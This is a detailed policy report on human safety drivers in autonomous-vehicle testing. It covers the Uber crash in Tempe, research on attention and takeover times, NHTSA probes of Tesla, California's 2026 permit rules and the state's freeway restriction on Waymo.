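With a human supervisor to catch mistakes, a company can put software on the road that it would not run alone. Templeton accepts this and even writes that "no system is too poor to deploy with safety drivers". But Koopman argues that software should not be on public roads if it tries to leave the road every few seconds, and that the supervisor should end the test. He also warned Congress of "significant incentives for companies to cut corners on safety" (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

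Templeton's argument holds only if the supervisor is good. With an attentive supervisor, the early software crashes once per million miles, a tenth as often as the improved software with nobody in the car. But if the supervisor misses 20 percent of the early software's errors, the car crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as the improved software on its own. A company that wants to test weak software should therefore have to show that its supervisors miss very little. It can do this for a few hundred trained employees, whom it can test and watch, but would find it much harder for more than a million customers.

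Tesla relies on those customers to develop cars that need no supervisor. *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (Widen and Koopman, Jurist, 2021) quotes Tesla's statement that unsupervised use depends on "reliability far in excess of human drivers as demonstrated by billions of miles". In January 2026, Musk put the requirement at 10 billion miles of data. In April, he guessed that customers would have unsupervised driving "probably in the fourth quarter", according to *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (Electrek, 2026). He had earlier promised full autonomy by 2018 and unsupervised driving by June 2025.

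Tesla's customers drive more miles in more places than a few hundred test cars would, so they will meet rare situations that the test cars would not. This makes the approach valuable if the main reason for road testing is to find mistakes nobody predicted.

Critics object that customers are doing a test driver's job without the training. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2021) observed that Tesla's system could drive without a human but could not yet do so safely, which was why it needed human drivers and testing. Widen and Koopman wanted regulators to apply the same oversight to Tesla's customers as to other companies' test drivers, writing that "we should not place the public at unreasonable risk". Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* likewise raised the concern that owners were serving as testers and putting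 others on the road at risk. All three were writing about a beta programme that had about 2,000 customers in 2021. The software is much better now, but on Koopman's reasoning that makes supervising it harder for customers.

The safety record does not settle whether a trial needs a human supervisor. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, said that Level 2 cars had been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than cars at Levels 3 to 5 combined. But there are vastly more Level 2 cars, so this raw count doesn't show that they are more dangerous per mile.

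By contrast, Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, reports that supervised Full Self-Driving is at least as safe as manual driving. It compares the two on the same type of road and in the same quarter, and acknowledges conditions it can't yet control for directly. But, as with the Bay Area rides, even a perfect comparison would measure *e* × *m* + *i* and reveal little about *e*.

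In April 2026 Musk told investors that the supervised system was "getting extremely good" (EVWire, *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript*, 2026). If he is right but the system is still not good enough to drive alone, its owners may well be in Koopman's valley.

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category of "computer driver", which would owe a duty of care under the ordinary law of negligence. Koopman calls negligence law "a far better fit" than relying only on product liability (*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Safe Autonomy, 2023). If a test car ran a red light, an injured person could argue that it had driven carelessly, without having to prove a defect in its design. A company that had to answer for its software's driving would gain less from having a supervisor to blame, and so would have less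 reason to put weak software on the road. How much less would depend on how courts divided the fault between the company and the supervisor.

### Unions and permanent supervisors

Trade unions go further than most safety researchers and want a human operator in the vehicle even after trials end. After Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas, the Teamsters (2025) backed a state bill to require trained operators, which Brent Taylor, a Teamsters leader in Dallas, called "common sense". Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that by May 2026 labour groups had blocked proposals favourable to the industry in at least eight states that year.

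The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Embracing the future* replies that these laws are really meant to protect jobs. Jobs are certainly part of it, as the Washington drivers' letter devotes a section to the state's 30,000 or more for-hire drivers. But a union can care about jobs and still be right about safety, so the safety argument needs its own answer.

The letter's best argument is that airliners still carry two pilots, although autopilots are more than a century old. Templeton's essay suggests that cars are different because an airline pilot usually has plenty of time to work out what has gone wrong, except around landing, while a safety driver may have only a second. After hours of uneventful driving, the safety driver may need most of that second to notice the problem.

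The crash record also weakens the case for requiring supervisors at every company indefinitely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026). A supervisor might make these cars safer still, but the finding shows that a car without one need not be more dangerous than an ordinary human driver. A requirement is much easier to defend for companies that have not yet produced such evidence.

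### Cars that a supervisor could not drive

The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a supervisor could request a stop but could not steer around a cyclist. Tesla chose to leave out these controls, and their absence is not a reason to go without supervision, because it does not reduce the software's errors.

Tesla first ran its software in cars that a person could drive. Musk has said the monitors in those cars were there only because the company was "paranoid about safety", according to TechYes' *Tesla robotaxis spotted on public roads without safety monitors*. Even if that was the only reason, the monitors gave Tesla a chance to catch mistakes before it put the same kind of software in a car with no steering wheel.

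How much of that experience carries over depends on how similar the cars are. The software's handling of traffic rules should transfer well, but braking distances may differ, and so may the view from the cameras if they sit at a different height. A company can deal with this by fitting temporary controls to its prototypes and testing them with a safety driver first. If it skips that step, it might discover that the new car has trouble detecting road workers in lime-green vests only after the car hits one.

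## Choosing, placing and monitoring the supervisor

How much a supervisor helps depends largely on *m*, the share of the software's dangerous errors that the person misses. Companies have a good deal of control over *m* through whom they hire, where the supervisor sits, how long shifts last and whether anyone checks that the supervisor is watching the road. These choices have to counter people's difficulty in staying attentive, which psychologists had documented long before anyone built a self-driving car.

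### How quickly attention fades

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on long wartime patrols missed signals. He sat volunteers for two hours in front of a blank clock face whose single pointer moved in small, regular steps. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer took a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. In the results he published in 1948, volunteers missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and they did no better for the rest of the session.

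A road is more interesting to watch than a clock face, which should help a supervisor. But Mackworth's volunteers had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, and a supervisor in a good test car might go weeks without needing to intervene.

Another psychologist, Lisanne Bainbridge, described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operators get less practice, but have to take over in situations the machine can't handle, which is usually when the job is hardest. Safety drivers are in much the same position, although most of them still get practice from driving their own cars.

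The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed later research for its 2019 report on the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers had found the same complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and operators noticed failures less often when a system rarely failed. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor at this task".

Other researchers have measured how long people take to regain control. Typically, a simulated car drives itself, an alert sounds, and the experimenters time the driver's response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to regain control when there was no emergency. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about a third of a mile in 25.7 seconds. The paper also cites a 2019 meta-analysis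 of 129 studies, which found that the time depends on the urgency of the situation, the type of alert and whatever else the driver was doing.

These experiments fit Level 3 cars, which alert the driver, better than test cars, which may make a mistake without warning. Participants also know something is about to happen. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study, each participant took over nine times, and each alert came 30 to 60 seconds into a session. That design works well for comparing traffic densities and distracting tasks, but it can't show how weeks without an error affect a person's attention.

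*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) tracked participants' eyes in a simulator and found that they looked at a tablet more often when the car was driving than when they were. While the car was driving, they also looked at the speedometer and central mirror less often than during transitions between automated and manual driving.

Wang and Zhou's own study is more useful for trials because it covers real roads and takeovers that drivers mostly began themselves. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, in 99 car models with driver-assistance systems, and analysed 6,206 after removing planned turns, lane changes and stops. In 2,031 of those, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how soon the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed) was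 shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

Some of this is unavoidable, because brakes take time to work. Even so, a supervisor who takes over at what feels like the last safe moment has probably waited too long. The study's data include only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often people miss hazards altogether. Many of the drives also came from volunteers who contribute recordings from an open-source driving system and may be more attentive than most drivers.

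### The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's safety driver was alone in the car. She had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and on this trip the software had been driving continuously for about 19 minutes.

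The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Switches to "bicycle"; still predicts no collision | Looking down |
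| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

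An attentive person could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The safety driver said she had been using the car's test tablet, but its log showed no activity, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down at the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

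Uber had also weakened the car's automatic braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software did nothing for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent stops for hazards that didn't exist and to give the safety driver time to act, but the car didn't alert the driver during that second. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

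The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre that recreated the crash on a test track also found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

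Until autumn 2017, five months before the crash, Uber put a second employee in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave that job to the safety driver, using a simpler tablet, which let the company run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that removing the second person took away a lookout and gave the driver more to do. Having a colleague in the next seat also makes it much harder for a driver to watch television on the job.

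Uber could have caught the Tempe driver earlier, because its cars had driver-facing cameras. But it rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and the real number was probably higher. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Nobody had reported the Tempe driver, who received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

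The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The company had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. She was clearly negligent, but Uber had designed the car to depend on her in emergencies and rarely checked on her.

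### Running a trial with paid supervisors

Most of the published guidance on safety drivers is voluntary. SAE's J3018 covers the training and workload of "in-vehicle fallback test drivers" in road tests of prototypes at Levels 3 to 5. In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on selecting, training and overseeing safety drivers. California's rules are binding on companies that test there. Uber's reforms after Tempe are the most concrete example of these practices.

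**Selection.** Companies usually check for a valid licence and a clean driving record. Before the Tempe crash, Uber required candidates to be at least 21, with no major traffic violations in the previous three years. Such checks screen out reckless drivers, but not good drivers who are poor at monitoring an automated system. The NTSB ruled out the Tempe driver's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. A company could add a long, boring monitoring test to its hiring, though it would need to check whether the scores predict performance on the road.

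**Training.** California requires instruction in the technology and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Uber's original course lasted three weeks and used motorised dummies as jaywalking pedestrians. After the crash, Uber required 30 hours of instruction, written and driving tests, and annual recertification. Companies should also teach the software's particular weaknesses and update the training with every release. A safety driver who knows that the software can't predict jaywalkers has a reason to keep checking the edge of the road.

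**Shift length.** Uber had allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. It cut this to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2. Mackworth's results suggest a limit closer to half an hour, which would be practical if two people swapped seats. Shorter shifts mainly help with tiredness, but the NTSB found no evidence that the Tempe driver was tired. She looked away for 26.5 seconds about 15 minutes after reaching public roads.

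**One person or two.** In its 2018 guidance, Pennsylvania asked companies testing above 25 miles per hour to put a second person in the front of the car or give the driver extra training. By late 2019 every company testing in the state was using two people. If two people each missed 20 percent of errors independently, only 4 percent would get past both. But they would distract each other and come to trust the same software, so the gain would be smaller. A second person helps most when errors have become rare and the driver's attention is fading, which is also when the extra salary looks most wasteful.

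**What to log.** Uber's drivers marked each takeover as a response to critical or merely odd behaviour by the software. A company should also record where the driver was looking and how long the driver took to react, and replay drives to find errors that nobody noticed. It can estimate *m* by staging hazards on a closed course. If its supervisors catch 300 staged errors in a row, it can be about 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 errors of that kind. The hazards have to be a surprise, because supervisors who expect them will be more alert than usual.

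**When to stop.** It is best to write the rules for suspending a trial before it starts, while nobody is under pressure to continue. Reasonable triggers include a dangerous error that the supervisor missed, a run of attention alerts, and repeated takeovers for the same fault. After the crash, Uber let any employee report a concern and request a suspension. It also cut its test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that checks the driver's attention.

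### Driver's seat or passenger seat

Tesla's passenger-seat monitors in Austin were worse placed than a driver at the wheel, and how much worse depends partly on how sharply the car braked when they pressed the stop button.

Say a car is going 30 miles per hour when a pedestrian steps out 120 feet ahead. Emergency braking, at about 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity, stops the car in roughly 33 feet, which leaves the supervisor about two seconds to react. If the button triggers a comfortable stop, at about 0.3 times gravity, the car needs 100 feet, and the supervisor has less than half a second. A button that triggers full braking would recover most of the lost reaction time, but would make every unnecessary press more dangerous for the car behind.

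Sometimes braking is the wrong response. The NTSB listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator steered away and hit a parked car, which was presumably better than a head-on collision. A stop button would have left the car in the oncoming vehicle's path. In 25 others, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not analyse why, but a car that stops suddenly in its lane is at risk of being hit from behind.

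California's testing rules have no category for such a monitor either. The California DMV defines the driver's seat as a position from which a person can perform the whole driving task, and a stop button isn't enough for that. The department's definition of a passenger excludes anyone who monitors the vehicle.

The passenger seat suits a second supervisor, but not a lone one unless the software is already so good that the monitor is there mainly to help with stranded cars. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person there to take notes and help watch the road, while the person at the wheel only watched and drove.

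### Customers as supervisors

An employer can dismiss a safety driver who watches television, but a carmaker has to rely mostly on the car to keep its customers attentive. Customers also differ greatly in how much practice they get. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is an interview study of 17 people who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Some used it for less than half of their driving, and others for 90 percent or more.

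For years Tesla checked attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a resting hand puts on the steering wheel, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. If the sensor detected no torque for too long, the car warned the driver. This method doesn't detect where the driver is looking, which is what matters. Owners also learned to fool it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel.

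A camera facing the driver comes closer, with software that estimates from the head and eyes where the person is looking and triggers a warning after a few seconds of looking away. After the Tempe crash, Uber's system sounded a chime and also sent a report to the driver's manager. Carmakers can't easily copy the manager's review. Somebody can also cover the lens, and a driver who is staring at the road may still be thinking about something else.

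Carmakers outside the United States have less choice about whether to monitor drivers. *Driver-Net* (2025) gives 7 July 2026 as the date by which distraction-warning systems would become mandatory, which is the European Union's deadline for new cars. The paper also describes a stronger measure for Level 3 cars, which stop in a safe place if the driver isn't ready to take over.

Warnings need consequences, usually a lockout that stops the driver from using the system for a while. Tesla's early lockouts ended as soon as the driver parked and shifted back into drive, and a jury in a fatal crash case later heard that one owner had been locked out 23 times in three months. A lockout that lasts days is a much better deterrent. It may also annoy drivers into looking for ways around the monitoring, so the monitoring should be made harder to fool.

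### What US regulators have found about Tesla's drivers

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 into how well Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, kept drivers engaged. The investigation led to a recall in December 2023. In a filing quoted by NHTSA, Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks when drivers used Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

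NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query into whether the update worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that updated cars had by then been in at least 20 crashes. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on nearly all the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is unclear whether the query is still open.

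The investigations of Full Self-Driving concern a different problem, which is that the supervisor may not know there is anything to correct. In October 2024 NHTSA began looking into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a later stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect when the system's performance has degraded and to warn the driver. The case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's update for the problem might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News.

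NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asked Tesla how much time passes between the system first detecting poor visibility, warning the driver and switching off. Drivers can see fog, but they can't see what the cameras see, and glare that is only unpleasant for a person might hide a pedestrian from the software.

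A second investigation began in October 2025, after 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws with Full Self-Driving engaged, such as by running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Electrek reported in March 2026 on a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

| NHTSA case | Subject | Latest known step | Position in December 2026 |
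|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot recall, December 2023 | Controls too weak to prevent misuse | Update on almost 99 percent of cars by January 2026 | Remedy in place, but NHTSA has questioned whether it works |
| Autopilot recall query, April 2024 | Whether the update works | Information request, May 2024 | Unclear |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, October 2024 | Failure to detect degraded vision and warn drivers | Information request, July 2026 | Apparently open, with no recall announced |
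| Full Self-Driving and traffic laws, October 2025 | Red lights, wrong lanes | Information request, December 2025 | Apparently open, with no recall announced |

If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

Crash reports alone are a weak guide to how well customers supervise. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One concerned a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports suggested driver assistance was on, but investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed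 probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three other fatal crashes in federal records, which are published with parts left out. A record that a system was engaged doesn't show whether the driver was watching the road, looking at a phone or pressing the wrong pedal. To learn whether customers can do a safety driver's job, the public would need the data that Tesla's cars collect about their drivers.

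## Getting permission: what the rules require

California requires a permit for each stage of a self-driving car trial, and the first stage must have a person in the driver's seat. Texas and Arizona let a company start with the seat empty. Britain, Germany and China each give the supervisor a somewhat different legal role.

### California's three permits

California's DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 and considers them the most comprehensive in the United States, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can open a commercial service. The section numbers below refer to Title 13 of the state's code of regulations.

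A company that wants to run 100 ordinary-sized cars as taxis with only riders inside must test them off public roads before it applies, in conditions as close as practicable to those they will meet (§227.18(b)). It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, regardless of fleet size, through insurance, a bond or its own funds (§227.04(c)). The application fee is $3,600 for the first ten cars and $50 for each further ten (§227.28(a)), or $4,050 for 100 cars.

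The safety case takes far more work. It is the company's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk (§227.28(d)). The company must describe it under 14 headings, from software testing to what staff do after a crash. A few, such as remote operations, apply only when the car has no human driver.

The California DMV asks companies for a description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous" and that no single safety standard exists for companies to meet. According to the law firm Covington, companies still objected that the requirement went further than the industry's own definitions of a safety case, and they worried about showing trade secrets to outside reviewers. The DMV kept the requirement and promised confidentiality terms.

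The department did relax its proposal on updates. An earlier draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Now they provide one when they apply for a permit or when the department asks. A software release can change overnight how a car drives, so the department may be relying on a safety case for an older version.

### Who may sit in the car, and who may pay

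During the first stage, a trained test driver must sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over immediately (§§227.02(i) and 227.24(c)). Candidates must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time. They must also have had no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years (§227.34(b)). Their training must suit their experience and the maturity of the software (§227.36(c)).

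The sections of California's rules on test drivers set no shift limit for people testing cars, although truck testers must follow the usual limits on working hours. These sections also do not require a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. The state requires someone in the driver's seat but leaves it mostly to the company to keep that person attentive.

Under California's testing rules, a monitor in the passenger seat does not count as a test driver (§227.02(q)), so a car with only such a monitor would need the permit for driverless testing. A company may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them or take any other compensation for the ride (§227.24(f)). Tesla's original Austin service would have broken the rules in a second way, because its riders paid.

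### From 50,000 miles to an empty car

Before applying for driverless testing, the company must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with test drivers, across the whole operational design domain (§227.42(a)(1)). A fleet of 100 cars could do this in perhaps a week, with each car driving 500 miles.

Driving 50,000 miles can expose faults, but it can't show that a car is safe. By the rough figure used earlier, human drivers have a police-reported crash about once in 500,000 miles. A car exactly that good would have about a 90 percent chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without one, and a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a better than one-in-three chance. The test driver's interventions raise these chances further. The company must also give the department records of its system failures, crashes and hard braking (§227.42(c)), which are probably more informative than the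 mileage.

Heavy trucks need 500,000 test miles, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states (§227.42(a)(2)). Cars get no such allowance, and this inconsistency gives some support to Tesla's complaint about having to repeat its testing in California. However, a company with Tesla's resources could cover 50,000 miles very quickly.

Under the driverless permit, the company must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5 (§227.42(g)) and keep a communication link to each car. It must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and direct its cars out of an area within two minutes when officials close it (§227.42(f)). It must also tell local authorities where and when it will test (§227.42(e)), but they cannot veto the tests. Most Americans in the Consumer Reports survey wanted more local control than this.

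Remote drivers need individual permits and a driving record as clean as a test driver's (§227.38), but remote assistants need neither. The DMV reasoned that assistants only give guidance while the car keeps control, and that permits would be a burden because these staff change jobs often. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had supported permits for both groups. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after bad advice from an assistant suggests that the city was right to worry about assistants, but checking their driving records would have done little to prevent this. The rules do require training and certification for each type of request an assistant handles (§227.40(b)), which addresses the problem more directly.

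SFMTA also objected when the DMV dropped a requirement for a signal on the outside of the car to show whether the software was driving. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin. SFMTA wrote that this and related deletions "increase hazards to emergency response". A police officer walking up to a stopped car would find an outside signal easier to read.

For full commercial deployment, the company needs another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver (§228.08(a)(1)(A)). The DMV must then give public notice and determine that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term Covington notes the rules don't define. To charge for rides, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose rules did not change in April.

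A company with a driverless testing permit must cover 25,000 miles with test drivers before it can add a new area, road type or car model, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour (§227.42(b) and (o)). The department thus approves driverless testing for particular conditions. Tesla would presumably have to cover these miles in a version of the Cybercab with temporary controls.

### Why California took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways

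Besides approving or revoking permits, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, hours or roads, or require test drivers again (§227.46(b)). It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it must act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard" (§227.48(c)), meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV could finish investigating (§227.02(gg)).

On 11 November 2026 the department made that finding about Waymo and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order became public six days later. A DMV spokesperson said the main reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Three Waymo cars had just driven into a closed work area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, in which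 officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

After several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May, Waymo stopped using freeways until late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to correct the fault. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after these restrictions and corrections.

A Waymo spokesperson stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 work zone, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). That is relevant, but the legal test concerns how likely a severe injury is, and people working on foot beside a freeway have little protection from a car that ignores the cones. Waymo's good overall crash record doesn't resolve the concern either because, as Koopman and Widen argue, a good average is not enough.

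The order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), though some headlines described a complete ban on its cars. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported. In effect, the department again required human supervisors on freeways, where the software had repeatedly failed, and let the driverless service continue on city streets.

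The order covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

### The Teamsters' suit over driverless trucks

Until April, California did not allow autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds on its roads. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that the DMV had been working on rules for heavy driverless trucks since 2023, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep them off the road.

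On 5 August 2026, the Teamsters' California branch asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the new rules. Days later, the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (Popa, 2026). These permits require a safety driver behind the wheel.

The union mainly argues that the DMV avoided a duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. The first claim is about procedure, so the union could win on it even if the trucks were perfectly safe. The DMV could then study the economic effects and adopt much the same rules again.

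The DMV did impose conditions that weaken the second argument. A truck developer must complete a million miles of testing, at least 200,000 of them in California, before deploying trucks commercially without a driver. The department also kept trucks off most streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, citing homes, schools and crowded city centres. These conditions don't prove that the trucks will be safe, but they make it harder to argue that the department ignored the risk. If the union won and the court threw out the whole package, not just the truck provisions, the department could lose new tools that also apply to robotaxis, such as the notices that police can now issue to a company whose car breaks a traffic law.

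### What companies must report, and the Level 2 gap

For more than a decade, companies testing in California reported every disengagement caused by a technical failure or another safety concern. The April rules replaced these reports with records of "system failures", hard braking and cars stuck in traffic lanes. The DMV said that disengagements included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies had also opposed any expansion of the old reports.

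The DMV was right that raw disengagement counts mislead, but its replacement may miss important takeovers. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably (§§227.02(aa) and 227.56). The Uber car in Tempe had working sensors and computers, but its software failed to predict that a pedestrian would cross. If a safety driver had braked in time, Uber might have argued under this rule that there was no malfunction to report. The DMV could reasonably disagree, because the rule lists "software issue" among the possible causes, and it can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event. But it would first need to know about the takeover.

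The hard-braking reports might catch some of these cases. In February 2026, the California DMV described a hard-braking event as one in which the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), braking at more than half the force of gravity, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. That excludes near misses on 25-mile-per-hour streets and those where the driver avoided a crash by steering alone.

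The rules apply only to Levels 3 to 5 (§227.02(b)), so none of these reports covers a Level 2 car, even one that a company's app calls a robotaxi. Tesla's Bay Area service uses Level 2 cars and therefore avoids the driver, fare and mileage rules above. The DMV also can't restrict that service through an autonomous-vehicle permit, as it did with Waymo, because the service doesn't operate under one.

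A regulator could still argue that Tesla's Bay Area cars are Level 4 prototypes with drivers in them. California also describes an autonomous vehicle as one "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and lets the department consult product demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media (§227.02(h)). The rules still apply to a test vehicle when it has a safety driver (§227.02(g)). Tesla has long said that it is developing its customers' software to drive unsupervised, and it already runs cars in Texas with nobody inside.

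Tesla could reply that the same definition requires a car to be "capable" of operating without human monitoring, and that the version its hired drivers use cannot do so. The draft definition was worse for Tesla because, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), it would have covered a car designed with the goal of operating without monitoring, even if the car could not yet do so. California's regulators have treated the service as Level 2.

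Since 2021, a federal standing general order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. California now requires its permit holders to send the state copies of these reports, and will still require the same information if NHTSA withdraws the order (§227.54).

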